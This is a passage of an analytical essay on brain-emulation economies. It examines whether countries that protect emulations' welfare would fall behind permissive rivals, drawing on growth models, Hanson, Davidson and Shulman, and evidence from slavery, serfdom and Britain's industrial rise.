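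Hanson also thought that superorganisms might innovate much less. Copies that stay in different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that keeps returning to a single saved version would need one that does reasonably well on average, and that version may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Evolution has already shaped human minds for loyal teamwork, so he suspected that making them more loyal would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

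If he is right, a protecting economy would lose little by having no superorganisms. It could still lose a lot by guaranteeing survival, because under Hanson's contracts an emulation's life ends when her money runs out. A government that wanted to keep most of the gains would have to enforce terms that emulations had accepted before copying, and protect only those who had not agreed to them. Unlike a child born into poverty, a copy remembers agreeing to her situation. But she agreed before she knew whether she would wake up as the original or the copy, and she may feel differently when her money runs out.

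### When the gap stops widening

Protection would affect the size of a country's economy but not its long-run growth rate if growth came entirely from inventions that all countries share, and if the number of workers grew equally fast everywhere or not at all. A country that invested less, or whose workers rested more, would fall behind at first and then grow as fast as its rival.

The table compares this with growth by reinvestment. For shared technology, it uses the standard growth formula with a capital exponent of one third.

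| Policy | Yearly growth if growth comes from reinvestment | Lasting size relative to the lax economy if growth comes from shared technology |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.90 | 100% |
| A tenth of output moved from owners' consumption to welfare | 0.90 | 100% |
| A tenth of output moved from investment to welfare | 0.70 | 89% |
| Leisure that cuts output by a fifth | 0.70 | 72% |
| Leisure, plus the tenth from investment | 0.54 | 64% |

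In the shared-technology case, leisure eventually reduces output by more than a fifth because a poorer country also has less to invest. The economy of a country with both policies that reduce output would still stay almost two thirds as large as its rival's. If growth came from reinvestment and the two economies started out equal, the same policies would leave that country's economy less than 3 percent as large as its rival's after ten years.

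Hanson's model of growth with machine workers is fairly close to the shared-technology case. Most of its 45 percent yearly growth comes from the falling price of computers, and its formula for the growth rate has no term for how hard emulations work. If a protecting economy could buy computers at the same falling prices as other economies, longer holidays would make it smaller without slowing its growth. So the model does not by itself support the claim that lax countries would keep growing faster than protective ones. That would require either that growth come mainly from reinvestment, or that lax countries improve their technology faster and keep the improvements to themselves.

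An emulation economy would probably grow through both reinvestment and new inventions. While companies are still rapidly building hardware and factories, reinvestment would matter most, and the losses from protecting emulations would compound. They would compound less if physical limits slowed construction and inventions became the main source of growth.

### Guaranteed incomes and the number of copies

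Setting aside a tenth of output pays for decent lives only if few enough emulations share it. Bostrom thought that if copying were unlimited, a guaranteed income would go bankrupt even if society settled space. Copies can multiply exponentially, whereas a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only at a rate proportional to the square of elapsed time. Unless society limited copying, he expected scarcity to push average income down until people could no longer afford to copy themselves often.

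A government could, instead of capping the number of emulations, require anyone who makes a copy to set aside an endowment large enough for its interest to pay the copy's guaranteed income. The endowment would equal the yearly income divided by the interest rate, or 20 years' income at 5 percent interest. If capital in a fast-growing economy earned 90 percent a year, the endowment would be only about 13 months' income, so faster growth would make the guarantee easier to finance.

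The endowment stays invested, so the rule slows growth only to the extent that emulations spend interest that someone would otherwise have reinvested, and that some copies never get made because nobody will fund them. The rule would prevent lenders from financing copies who start life with only debt, and in Hanson's account those copies do much to push wages towards subsistence. But an endowment that paid out all its interest would fall short if interest rates later dropped, as they probably would when growth slowed. Its managers would have to reinvest some of the earnings or start with a larger sum.

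Hanson argued about such limits by email with the bioethicist James Hughes in 2006. Hughes thought Hanson's picture of subsistence wages left out democratic politics, since minimum wages, taxes and safety laws affect what people earn. He proposed requiring uploads to spend at least 30 percent of their processing time on their own enrichment. In the running example, such a rule would cut growth from 0.9 to 0.6 if all machinery stood idle during that time. If emulations worked in shifts and their hardware made up a tenth of capital, growth would fall only to about 0.86.

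Hanson replied that only population controls far more severe than China's could keep wages well above the cost of making an upload. Any law that raised wages that much would prevent most uploads from existing. Hughes accepted that regulation would reduce the incentive to make copies. He compared regulation to compulsory schooling, which made children less useful as workers and gave parents less economic reason to have them. Estimates of growth could not settle whether this counted against regulation, because the two disagreed about the ethics of creating people. Hughes thought it did not, because he believed that only people who exist have rights. Hanson thought that creating someone whose life is worth living is good, so preventing vast numbers of such lives was a serious objection to regulation, although not necessarily a decisive one.

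They also disagreed about enforcement. Hanson imagined a business that needs 10,000 workers in a country where an upload costs $1 a year to run but the legal wage is $100 a year. An owner who follows the law pays $1 million a year for labour. If he secretly runs 10,000 copies of himself instead, he pays $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies are unlikely to report him. Hanson thought inspectors might need to check every computer that could run an upload efficiently to stop this. He found it hard to imagine regulation raising wages to more than ten times their unregulated level.

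Hughes answered that employers evade labour laws today, and that governments should enforce those laws better rather than abandon them. He expected technology to make surveillance cheaper, much as automatic cameras can catch speeding drivers without more police. But the two agreed that enforcement would require some form of global governance, because employers could otherwise move to places with no minimum wage.

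Even Hanson's upper limit might allow generous treatment of emulations, because a small share of a very productive economy's output could pay for it. If subsistence pay for the whole workforce took 1 percent of output, ten times that pay would take 10 percent. If the extra 9 percent came entirely from investment, growth in the running example would fall from 0.9 to 0.72. Employers would also make fewer copies at the higher wage, so the full loss of growth would be larger.

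### Taxing a practice instead of banning it

Hanson preferred a tax on copies to a ban. Copying could continue wherever it was worth more than the tax, but the tax was not meant to make emulations better off. Hanson noted that, counted per copy, it would take from the poor to pay relatively rich humans. He also warned that especially heavy taxes on emulations might be unwise, because he thought full integration into society was the best way to keep the peace with them. A government could avoid this problem by spending the revenue on the emulations themselves.

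Bostrom made a similar case about uploads handing over their thinking to specialised mental modules. He worried that they would hand over more and more of it until nobody conscious remained. But he thought a ban would be costly if many tasks were done best this way, and that it would be more efficient to tax the practice and subsidise the kinds of mind worth preserving, so that people would use modules only where they brought the greatest returns.

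The same reasoning applies to a tax on running copies for an hour and then deleting them. An employer whose workers became five times as productive this way would pay a substantial tax to continue, while one who gained only 10 percent would probably stop. The country would keep the most valuable uses and avoid many of the deletions. But a tax would not satisfy someone who thinks that deleting an unwilling emulation is murder, which governments usually ban rather than tax.

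### Did forced labour make past economies richer?

Some lax economies might let owners force emulations to work. The evidence from slavery and serfdom on how force affects output is less favourable to coercion than one might expect.

Wright (2022) argued in *Slavery and the Rise of the Nineteenth-Century American Economy* that slavery did not play a leading role in accelerating American growth. The slave states discouraged immigration, invested too little in transport and failed to educate most of their people. Wright thought it unclear whether they even grew more cotton than free family farmers would have in the same region.

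Other economists have credited enslaved workers with a large part of the growth that did occur. Equitable Growth's *New research shows slavery’s central role in U.S. economic growth* describes a working paper that estimates they accounted for 18.7 to 24.3 percent of the growth in commodity output per person from 1839 to 1859. They made up only 12 percent of the population in 1859. The estimate does not contradict Wright, because it doesn't measure what the same people would have produced if they had been free.

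Coercion made people work harder. Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, estimated that enslaved people in 1860 produced farm labour worth about $60 a year per person, counting children, compared with $40 on free farms in the South. Farm output in the slave states was 33 percent lower in 1880, after emancipation, than in 1860. The historians they cite attribute the fall mainly to freed people choosing to work less rather than damage from the Civil War.

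Hornbeck and Logan nevertheless calculated that emancipation brought gains equivalent to a 4 to 35 percent rise in national productivity. They counted all the costs of producing output, including those that fell on enslaved people, and subtracted them from its value. Their lowest estimate uses a cost of enslavement of $100 a year per person, based on the extra pay that freed workers demanded to return to gang labour. Their highest uses $420, based on what people typically require to accept a greater risk of death. They then subtracted the $60 from each figure and multiplied the difference by four million people.

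Counting freed people's escape from suffering as a gain makes sense when judging whether slavery did more harm than good. But a country cannot invest that gain or build weapons with it, so a comparison of rival powers should use output, which fell in the former slave sector after emancipation.

Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025), in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, found that the US economy as a whole could have produced more without slavery. They combined 1860 census records on free and enslaved workers in every county with data on wages and output, and built a model in which free people choose where to live and how hard to work, while slaveholders make those choices for the enslaved. When they simulated emancipation, agriculture shrank by 5.4 percent, but manufacturing grew by 26.5 percent and services by 21 percent. Total output rose by 9.1 percent, partly because freed people left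 southern farms for more productive work elsewhere. The simulation assumes that freed people could move freely, but Black southerners seem to have faced further barriers after the war, possibly including racial violence and laws that restricted their movement.

Russia freed its serfs in 1861, and the result there is easier to measure. Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018), in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, compared provinces where most farm workers had been serfs with provinces that relied mainly on free labour. They tested whether output rose more where there had been more serfs, after allowing for each province's existing trend. Serfs had made up from 0.1 to 83 percent of the rural population, so the reform changed some provinces far more than others. The American Economic Association's summary, *This land is my land* (2018), reports that abolition raised Russia's GDP by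 17.7 percent, with gains of 16 percent in agriculture and 37 percent in industry.

The likely reason is that serfs had been holding back. If a serf showed that he could produce more, his landlord could demand more the next year, so he had little reason to try. Economists call this a ratchet effect. Emancipation fixed the payments, so former serfs could keep whatever they produced beyond them. Markevich and Zhuravskaya found that farm productivity rose only in provinces where landlords had been unable to commit to stable demands, which supports this explanation. About three quarters of the gain from emancipation came within ten years, so it looks more like a one-off rise in output than a permanent increase in the growth rate.

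### Workers chosen because they are willing

These findings would apply to emulations forced to work, and they suggest that owners might get less out of them than they hoped. An emulation who knew that her employer would make a million copies of her from her best hour of work, then delete them all, would have a strong reason never to work that well. The employer would face the same problem as the Russian landlord, although he could inspect her software for signs that she was holding back.

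But a lax economy might need very little force. Nineteenth-century landowners had to extract work from whoever lived on their estates, whereas Hanson expected investors in emulations to find and copy the few people most willing to do the work. Such workers would have no reason to hide what they could do. Their owners would also have more reason to educate them than the slave states had, because each educated worker could be copied. The history of slavery and serfdom, which is evidence about coerced labor, is therefore little guide to an economy of enthusiastic volunteers.

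A protecting economy could recruit the same volunteers. If its laws gave every emulation a right to leisure but let them work instead, those who loved their jobs would take little time off, and the right would barely slow growth. Over time, though, employers would fill their posts with copies of emulations who never took a day off. To prevent this, the government would have to make leisure compulsory and accept the full loss of growth, including the loss from imposing leisure on workers who did not want it.

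## How quickly does a growth gap become dominance, and what is a head start worth?

A country that pays for its emulations' welfare with money it would otherwise invest loses some growth every year. How soon a lax rival becomes much larger depends on the growth gap (the difference between their yearly growth rates) and the country's head start (how many times larger it was than the rival when the rival began to grow fast).

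If both economies grow at steady exponential rates, the protecting economy's size relative to the lax one after t years is

H × exp(−gap × t)

where H is the head start. The lead is gone when this ratio falls to 1, which takes

ln(H) / gap

years. In the running example, which uses invented figures and is not a forecast, the lax economy grows at 0.9 a year and the protecting one at 0.7, so the gap is 0.2. A protecting economy that starts out ten times as large stays ahead for 2.3 / 0.2 = 11.5 years. The lax economy then needs another 23 years to go from equality to 99 times its rival's size.

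The table gives the same figures for other kinds of protection.

| Protection in the running example | Growth gap | Years a tenfold lead lasts | Years from equality to 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure, with other emulations covering the shifts (emulation hardware is a tenth of capital) | 0.024 | 94 | 188 |
| A tenth of output moved from investment to welfare | 0.20 | 11.5 | 23 |
| The same, plus leisure that leaves machines idle | 0.36 | 6.4 | 12.8 |
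| No deleting of copies after each task (emulation hardware is half of capital) | 0.50 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

Under steady growth, a head start delays the outcome but doesn't change it. Each tenfold increase in the lead adds the same delay, so with a growth gap of 0.2 a hundredfold lead lasts 23 years and a thousandfold lead 34.5. Halving the gap doubles how long any lead lasts. A government with a tenfold lead would therefore gain as much time by finding protections that reduce growth by half as much as by starting out a hundred times as large as its rival. If protection lowers the level of output but not its growth rate, the gap is zero and a big enough head start lasts indefinitely.

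All these times would shrink if both economies grew faster in the same proportion. In the running example, a tenfold lead lasts about 15 doublings of the lax economy. If that economy doubled every month, as Hanson has suggested, the lead would last about 15 months. Binder's figures imply a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, and at that rate the lead would last about 25 years.

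### Starting early and starting late

No country is ten times as large as all its possible rivals, so a protecting economy would probably have to get most of its head start by adopting emulations first. Suppose two countries are equal in size, and the protecting one begins growing at a rate of 0.7 a year while the other still grows at an ordinary 0.03. After a year, the protecting country is almost twice as large as the other. If the other country then adopts emulations under lax rules, it catches up in a little over three years. To build a tenfold lead, the protecting country would have to start about three and a half years early.

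If the lax country starts a year earlier, it grows as much relative to its rival in that year as it would in more than four years of competing against one that spends a tenth of its output on welfare. A government that delayed emulations while it worked out how to protect them could easily lose more growth from the delay than from the protections.

These calculations assume that the late starter learns nothing from the early one and that growth stays steady. There are reasons to think growth might not stay steady.

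### When bigger economies grow faster

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which is about countries that lead in AI, covers superexponential growth, in which the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. Davidson argues that growth would accelerate this way once output could buy more labour of every kind, although he notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

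If growth accelerated, a larger economy's lead would widen even if its rival followed the same growth path. In Davidson's example, one of two countries on the same path is 50 percent larger, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth of about 3 percent a year. It stays 14 years ahead, but as growth speeds up, output increases more over those 14 years. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large and produces more than 99 percent of the two countries' combined output.

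The equation Davidson used is

Y = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t)

where Y0 is output at the start, t is time and k measures how strongly size speeds up growth. An economy that follows this equation grows at a rate of k times its current output, so each time it doubles in size, its growth rate doubles too. Its output would become infinite at time 1/(k Y0). No real economy could do that, so at some point the equation must stop applying. Until then, the economy with the larger k Y0, which is simply its growth rate at the start, runs away first.

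Davidson gave every country the same k, but we can model protection as slowing growth by giving the protecting economy a lower one. Suppose its k is 20 percent lower than the lax economy's and it starts 30 percent larger. Its initial growth rate is then 4 percent higher than its rival's (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04), and under the equation it stays ahead permanently. If growth rates were instead constant and the lax economy's were higher by 0.2 per year, the same head start would last 1.3 years.

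If the economies started at the running example's growth rates, a protecting economy would need a head start of more than 29 percent to win permanently. If it also let machines stand idle during leisure, it would need 67 percent. Both are far more achievable than the tenfold lead that would only delay defeat if growth were steady.

But without a sufficient lead, a protecting economy would fall behind much faster under superexponential growth. If the two economies in the running example started out equal and each followed Davidson's equation, the lax one would be 99 times as large as the other after 1.1 years, instead of the 23 years it would take under steady growth. It would also need to grow only about 440-fold to get there, whereas under steady growth it would have to grow almost a billion-fold, which physical limits might well prevent.

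A narrow win would also matter only if growth accelerated to an implausible degree. Suppose the lax economy's initial growth rate is 0.9 and the protecting economy starts 30 percent larger. After six months the lead has barely changed, and after a year the protecting economy is about twice as large as the lax one. For the size ratio to reach 99 to 1, the protecting economy would have to be doubling about every three hours.

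Suppose instead that growth stops accelerating once the lax economy is doubling every month, and that protection still reduces the growth rate by a fifth after that. The protecting economy's lead rises to about 66 percent and then shrinks, and the lax economy overtakes it about 15 months after the start. The same head start would have lasted about as long under steady growth. So superexponential growth makes a small lead permanent only if the acceleration lasts long enough, if protection stops slowing growth once the acceleration ends, or if the leader uses its temporary lead to secure something lasting, such as unclaimed resources in space.

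Emulations may not cause this kind of growth. According to Open Philanthropy, world growth has accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years, although output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the past 150. One explanation is that for most of history, higher output led to more people, more capital and better technology, all of which raised output further. Higher output stopped leading to more people when richer people began having fewer children. Emulations would restore this link, because a richer economy could build more of them.

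In *Brain emulation economies*, by contrast, Hanson described growth within each historical age as steady. If the emulation age followed this pattern, the arithmetic of steady growth would apply within it. The Y = AK formula also gives steady growth unless a bigger economy becomes more productive, for example by employing more researchers. Superexponential growth therefore depends more on inventions than on copying.

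### The largest bloc wins

Davidson raised an important objection to his own argument. His equation assumes each country grows entirely from its own resources, but countries trade. If the United States and Britain trade extensively, their growth depends on the size of their combined economy, and bigger trading blocs grow faster than smaller ones.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to outgrow everyone else alone, the remaining countries could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Above that level, it could refuse any trade that threatened its lead. Davidson doubted that a country with a quarter could pass half through trade, because its share would shrink toward zero if negotiations failed, leaving it little bargaining power.

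The threshold shifts when economies have different rules. If protection makes k a fifth lower, a protecting bloc needs about 56 percent of world output to run away first, while a lax bloc needs about 44 percent. This handicap is fairly small. Protecting countries that began with 60 percent of world output and traded mainly with one another would win this kind of race, even if all other countries allowed unrestricted copying.

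The objection weakens Hanson's claim that a few permissive places would soon dominate the world. If a lax enclave with 1 percent of world output faced a single protecting bloc that had started at the same time, it would catch up in 23 years under steady growth with a gap of 0.2, but would never catch up under Davidson's equation.

An enclave that started much earlier might still outproduce everyone else combined, but its output would have to double between six and seven times before they began. That would take about five years at the running example's growth rate, but less than seven months at Hanson's rate of one doubling a month. At Hanson's rate, other governments would have to make most of a decade's worth of decisions in half a year, or stop the enclave by other means.

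Davidson did a similar calculation for a single company with $1 trillion of machinery and nine months before competitors caught up. Its machinery would have to double every month to exceed the world's stock of about $400 trillion in that time. He initially thought this unlikely, because he expected that soon after AI could do all human work, machinery would double about once a year. He later found it more plausible if AI had first improved itself a lot.

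In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one reader argued that even a country the size of Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead in AI, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. But when he assumed that Israel had 5 percent of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, he decided that the United States would catch up fairly quickly. His example worked only if he stipulated that the United States would still need six months. A country with far more computers could also run far more emulated minds once it knew how, so a small country's advantage would depend on how long it kept the method secret.

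Even a bloc with more than half of world output might struggle to do without the rest, because no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagined that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. The largest bloc would still be the largest, and at the protecting economy's growth rate of 0.7, output would recover in about 19 months. He thought the bloc would more likely withdraw gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get a deal that preserved its lead.

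The members might also worry about being left behind later themselves. If 51 of 100 equal participants can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer that nobody starts. Davidson thought a shared ideology was one of the better reasons to expect a bloc to hold together anyway. A shared belief that emulations deserve protection might have this effect, but only if members resisted the temptation to relax the rules.

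### How far did Britain get?

Britain's industrial revolution is the obvious historical case of one country growing faster than the rest. Davidson, in a note to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, put Britain's share of world output at 1 percent in 1500 and 8 percent in 1900. The United States now produces 1 unit of output for every 3 produced elsewhere. If its output grew eightfold relative to other countries', it would produce 8 units for every 3, or 72 percent of the total. The same gain would raise China's share from about a fifth of world output to two thirds.

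In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi gave Britain a steeper rise, from about 1 percent to about 15. He suggested that a similar acceleration might take some country from about 15 percent to perhaps 95, a point he said he first heard from Shulman. The 95 percent figure seems too high even on his own numbers. Going from 1 to 15 percent makes a country about 17 times as large relative to the rest of the world, and the same gain would take a country from 15 percent to about 75 percent.

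The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, in *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*, are much closer to Davidson's. They imply the following shares:

| Year | United Kingdom | Western Europe and its main settler offshoots |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | 18% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 23% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 26% |
| 1870 | 9.1% | 44% |
| 1913 | 8.3% | 55% |
| 1950 | 6.5% | 57% |
| 1998 | 3.3% | 46% |

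Britain's share never comes close to 15 percent. It had also grown about two and a half times by 1700, before the industrial revolution, so Davidson's eightfold rise includes a lot of growth that industrialization didn't cause. Between 1700 and 1870, Britain's output relative to the rest of the world rose about 3.4-fold. A gain of that size would take the United States to about 53 percent, barely over the threshold.

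Britain's growth gap was small compared with the one in the running example. From 1820 to 1870, its economy grew by about 2 percent a year and the rest of the world's by about 0.8 percent. At those rates, Britain would have taken about 240 years from 1820 to reach half of world output. But between 1870 and 1913, the rest of the world grew slightly faster than Britain. According to *British Economic Growth and Development*, other countries had begun to imitate its industrial revolution, and by the early twentieth century the United States led in income per person.

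The wider group of industrial countries passed half of world output, as one would expect from Davidson's argument about blocs, but by 1998 its share had fallen below half again. This is only weak evidence against his argument, because these countries traded with the rest of the world, fought two world wars against each other and by then had fairly steady growth rates. It does show that passing half of world output is not enough by itself to leave everyone else behind.

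Hanson's *History of Transition Inequality* finds that leaders gained more from earlier transitions than from later ones. The first humans displaced their rivals far more completely than later leaders did. Farming peoples who spread into Europe, Africa and Bali seem to have contributed only 20 to 50 percent of the later population there, because the locals learned to farm fast enough to survive. Western Europeans made up about 18 percent of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson estimates that starting the industrial revolution raised their relative number of descendants by a factor of less than 2.5.

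Hanson hoped this pattern might continue. But he was counting descendants, and acknowledged that the Europeans gained more in output. Rich countries stopped turning extra output into extra people, whereas a lax economy would turn it into emulations as fast as it could. Britain also became a leading military power with less than a tenth of world output, so a country may not need close to 99 percent of world output to get its way.

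Assadi added that growth might accelerate in many countries at nearly the same time, in which case the balance of power might hardly change. If protective and lax economies adopted emulations at the same time, the only head start would be any existing difference in size, and any further gap would come only from their different rules.

### Does waiting make things worse for a latecomer?

If fear of emulations led governments everywhere to delay them, the race would start later but, as Hanson warned in 1994, might move faster. By then, better computers would make emulations cheap to copy and able to run very fast from the beginning, so the first of them might fill nearly every job before anyone could produce alternatives. He concluded that delay would increase both the advantage of going first and the risk of military and social instability.

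Hanson was thinking of individuals here. He imagined billions of copies of the first few dozen people to become emulations, and worried about equally qualified people who came later. His reasoning extends to countries if they have unequal access to the method.

Anders Sandberg described the mechanism in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), which summarises a talk he gave with Shulman. If a shortage of computing power is the last obstacle researchers overcome, the first human-level system will use about as much computing power as they can afford. Few computers will be left over for more copies, and the speed at which factories can build computers will limit growth. But if software or neuroscience holds researchers up while computers improve, they will have enough spare hardware to run many copies immediately. Sandberg and Shulman mainly had AI in mind, but Sandberg noted that the same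 applies to brain emulation.

Sandberg (2014) later tried to estimate how much spare hardware there might be. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* generated 100,000 scenarios with different assumptions about computing costs, project budgets, brain scanning and neuroscience. Computing power was the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of them, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. A million dollars would initially run at most one emulation if computing power came last, but often many more if it came earlier. The number stayed below 1,000 in the densest part of the results but reached several billion in the most extreme quarter.

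Sandberg warned that these results mostly reflect his own guesses. When he used a different set of data on computing costs, neuroscience came last in 51 percent of scenarios and computing power in only 32 percent. A later start would also not necessarily be more sudden, because computing power tended to come last in the model's later scenarios. Suddenness depends on which technology comes last, so a law that stopped brain scanning but let chip-makers carry on would make a sudden start more likely, while a shortage of chips would make it less likely.

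A sudden start could do large but temporary harm to a country that adopts emulations late. Suppose spare computers let a lax economy multiply its output by five as soon as emulations work, after which it grows at 0.9 a year. A rival that started at the same size and kept growing at 0.03 would be about one twelfth as large after a year. If the rival then adopted emulations and had equally many spare computers, its own fivefold jump would cancel out the first, and the lax economy would be only about 2.4 times as large, because of the rival's year of lost growth.

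The head start would not cancel out if the leader used that year to improve its emulations. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), Shulman argued that the first project to make emulations cheaper than human researchers would get a far higher return on its research spending than anyone else. It could rent computers and run emulated researchers on them, whose improvements would make every rented computer more productive. The more hardware was available, the more each improvement would be worth. This kind of feedback could make growth superexponential, and the spare computers left by a long delay would strengthen it.

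Hanson replied that making a profitable product does not give a company an advantage at finding new ways to make money, since anyone else with wealth can also invest in research. A company that employs its own emulated researchers also effectively pays the market price for them, because it gives up the rent that customers would have paid. The economist James Miller added that investors would finance a slower competitor if they expected it to be profitable in the long run.

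Shulman answered that the only company that knew the method would have good reason not to sell it, because buyers could copy the design and the company would lose a monopoly whose value was still rising. He also doubted that courts could enforce repayment against a borrower that had become powerful enough to ignore them.

Hanson's objection is strongest if the leader rents out its emulations. A protecting country could then hire the same emulated researchers as everyone else, and would mainly miss out on the profit from renting them out. If the leader kept its emulations for its own projects, a latecomer with plenty of money and computers could still fall further behind until it worked out how to make emulations itself.

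## Could a lax economy buy out a protecting one?

A country's output counts everything people produce on its territory, even if foreigners own the land, factories and companies. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources, for example, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay on who would own the world's wealth once machines could do all the work. Investors from a lax economy might therefore come to own most of a protecting one without force. Residents of the protecting economy could also own much of the lax one.

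In his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Davidson imagined American AI systems running German factories. The manufacturing would stay in Germany. If a single American company supplied the AI, it could charge a monopoly price and take most of the gains. If several competed, the German owners might keep most of the gains. Davidson asked whether American companies could eventually buy up most of the world's physical capital, but left the question open.

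### How a buyout would go

Suppose a protecting country has a sunny plain suited to solar power. Investors in a lax economy need more energy every year and have already used the best sites at home, so they bid for the plain. Each landowner sells once the offer exceeds what the land is worth to her. The same happens with mines, power stations and computing hardware. The new owners sell their electricity to whoever pays most, which may be a factory making goods for the lax economy. Emulations who rent their hardware must match that price to keep running. Residents end up owning very little, and the emulations can barely afford electricity even though the government still protects them.

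Selling land to a foreigner does not change which country's laws apply to it, so a foreign employer on the plain would still have to give emulations their leisure. But owners can ship hardware abroad, replace it elsewhere when it wears out, or use the land for an automated power station that employs no emulations. The protecting state would then have fewer emulations to protect, even though its territory had not shrunk.

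Richer investors also have no reason to pay more for an asset than it will earn. Investors in a lax economy can build factories and computers at home. In the running example, whose figures are invented rather than forecast, an owner in the lax economy earns 1.9 a year on each unit of capital after wear. If the protecting government takes a tenth of output for its emulations, an owner in the protecting economy keeps only 1.7. Investors from the lax economy would have little reason to buy factories there, and the protecting country's residents would have a reason to build their next ones abroad.

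This could happen quickly. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal capital in two countries. One country raises its taxes, so she puts all new investment in the other. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the low-tax country has twice as much of her capital after around a decade. At 100 percent, this takes a year. Computer chips also lose about 30 percent of their value each year, so if a country stopped attracting new ones, its stock would lose half its value in about two years.

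Nobody can build more land, so a lax investor might well want to buy it. If rent R grows at a rate g, and other investments earn r, land is worth

R / (r − g)

With r at 5 percent and g at 3 percent, land costs 50 years' rent. With r at 190 percent and g at 90 percent, as in the running example's lax economy, it costs only one year's rent. An owner who sold and spent the money would give up an income that would grow about 8,000-fold in ten years. But a protecting government could also afford to buy a lot of land at that price.

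Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at only about 5 percent today. They expect this share to stay low for a long time and then presumably rise towards 100 percent as people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. So a protecting economy that sold its land would give up little income at first but could later lose nearly all its income.

Tenants would suffer sooner than landowners. Caplan, writing on Econlib (2011), agreed with Hanson that humans could live well off their land and capital. One reader objected that land rents would soar, leaving anyone without enough land in trouble. A protected emulation whose guaranteed income is a fixed sum of money could face the same trouble. If the government gave her a share in land or power stations instead, her income would rise with energy prices.

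### Who ends up owning the capital?

An investor's wealth grows at her rate of return minus the fraction of her wealth she spends each year. So when everyone can buy the same investments, those who spend the smallest fraction eventually own the largest share.

Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that the most patient households would eventually own all the capital, and Becker (1980) proved it in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. In this kind of model, households differ in how heavily they discount the future, and the return on capital falls as capital accumulates. A household starts spending its savings once the return drops below its discount rate. The most patient households keep saving until the return falls to their own rate, and by then they hold all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

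The result seems to favour the lax economy, because a country that spends a tenth of its output on emulations resembles a less patient household. But it assumes that households never change how patient they are and that each is too small to affect the return on capital. A household that owned nearly everything would notice that its own saving was lowering its returns, and might save less. The result also depends on falling returns. If growth comes from reinvestment and returns stay at 1.9, less patient households never come to prefer running down their savings. Their wealth keeps growing while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero, which is the milder of the two fates Bostrom described.

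Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, added uncertainty. They showed that if investors can bet on or insure against every possible event, only their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs determine who survives. Their later survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), gives each investor a survival index:

log β − I

Here β is the weight she gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's, and I measures how far her beliefs are from the true probabilities. Any investor whose index is below the highest eventually loses her whole share. Suppose two investors bet repeatedly on a fair coin. One knows it is fair and has a β of 0.95, which gives her an index of −0.051. The other thinks heads comes up 60 percent of the time but has a β of 0.98, which gives her an index of −0.041. The more patient investor ends up with everything even though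 she is wrong about the coin.

The index can fail when some risks have no market. Optimists may bid an asset's price so high that better-informed investors spend instead of saving, and so fall behind. An emulation economy would probably lack some markets too, since it is hard to see who could insure against a dominant foreign power seizing everyone's property.

The result also assumes that total consumption cannot grow without limit. An economy that doubled every year would violate this assumption for as long as its growth lasted. Saving in such an economy would also depend on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. Someone who expects to be a thousand times richer in eight years, but to benefit little from the extra wealth, has little reason to save. Emulations who already had secure and comfortable lives might feel this way, so a protecting economy might need its government to save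 in order to keep its share.

Trammell and Patel apply similar reasoning to a world where machines do all the work. They expect nearly everything to go eventually to those who start out richest, save the most, commit to go on saving, and take the right amount of risk. The Kelly rule sets that amount by maximising the expected logarithm of the investor's wealth, which allows large bets but never ones that could ruin her. None of these traits depends on the laws where the investor lives, and a protecting economy with a head start would already be the richest.

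### Investing in the rival

In 1994, Hanson advised readers who expected to see emulations to diversify their assets, so that a large fall in wages would hurt them less. He suggested mutual funds, real estate and, if possible, selling a fraction of their future wages for other kinds of capital. He said those who did not want to be copied in large numbers should get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". He was advising individuals, but a protecting country could also diversify by buying shares in the lax economy.

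The benefit depends on the kind of protection. Suppose the protecting country gives its emulations leisure that leaves machines idle, so capital yields 1.6 at home and 2 abroad. As before, residents invest half of what their capital produces. The table shows how fast their wealth grows if they hold a fixed share of it in the lax economy.

| Share of wealth held abroad | Growth of residents' wealth | Years for lax owners to go from equally rich to 99 times as rich |
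|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 23 |
| Half | 0.80 | 46 |
| Four fifths | 0.86 | 115 |
| All | 0.90 | Never |

Investing abroad would shrink the home economy at first, but not necessarily for long. If residents moved half their capital abroad, the home economy would fall to half its former size. Profits from abroad would then help pay for new capital at home, and after about seven years the home economy would be larger than if all the capital had stayed.

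If protection instead means that emulations spend a tenth of output, owning foreign shares does not help residents. The tenth comes out of investment wherever residents earn their money, so their wealth still grows at 0.7. To keep up with owners in the lax economy, residents would have to cut their own consumption from 50 to 40 percent of output.

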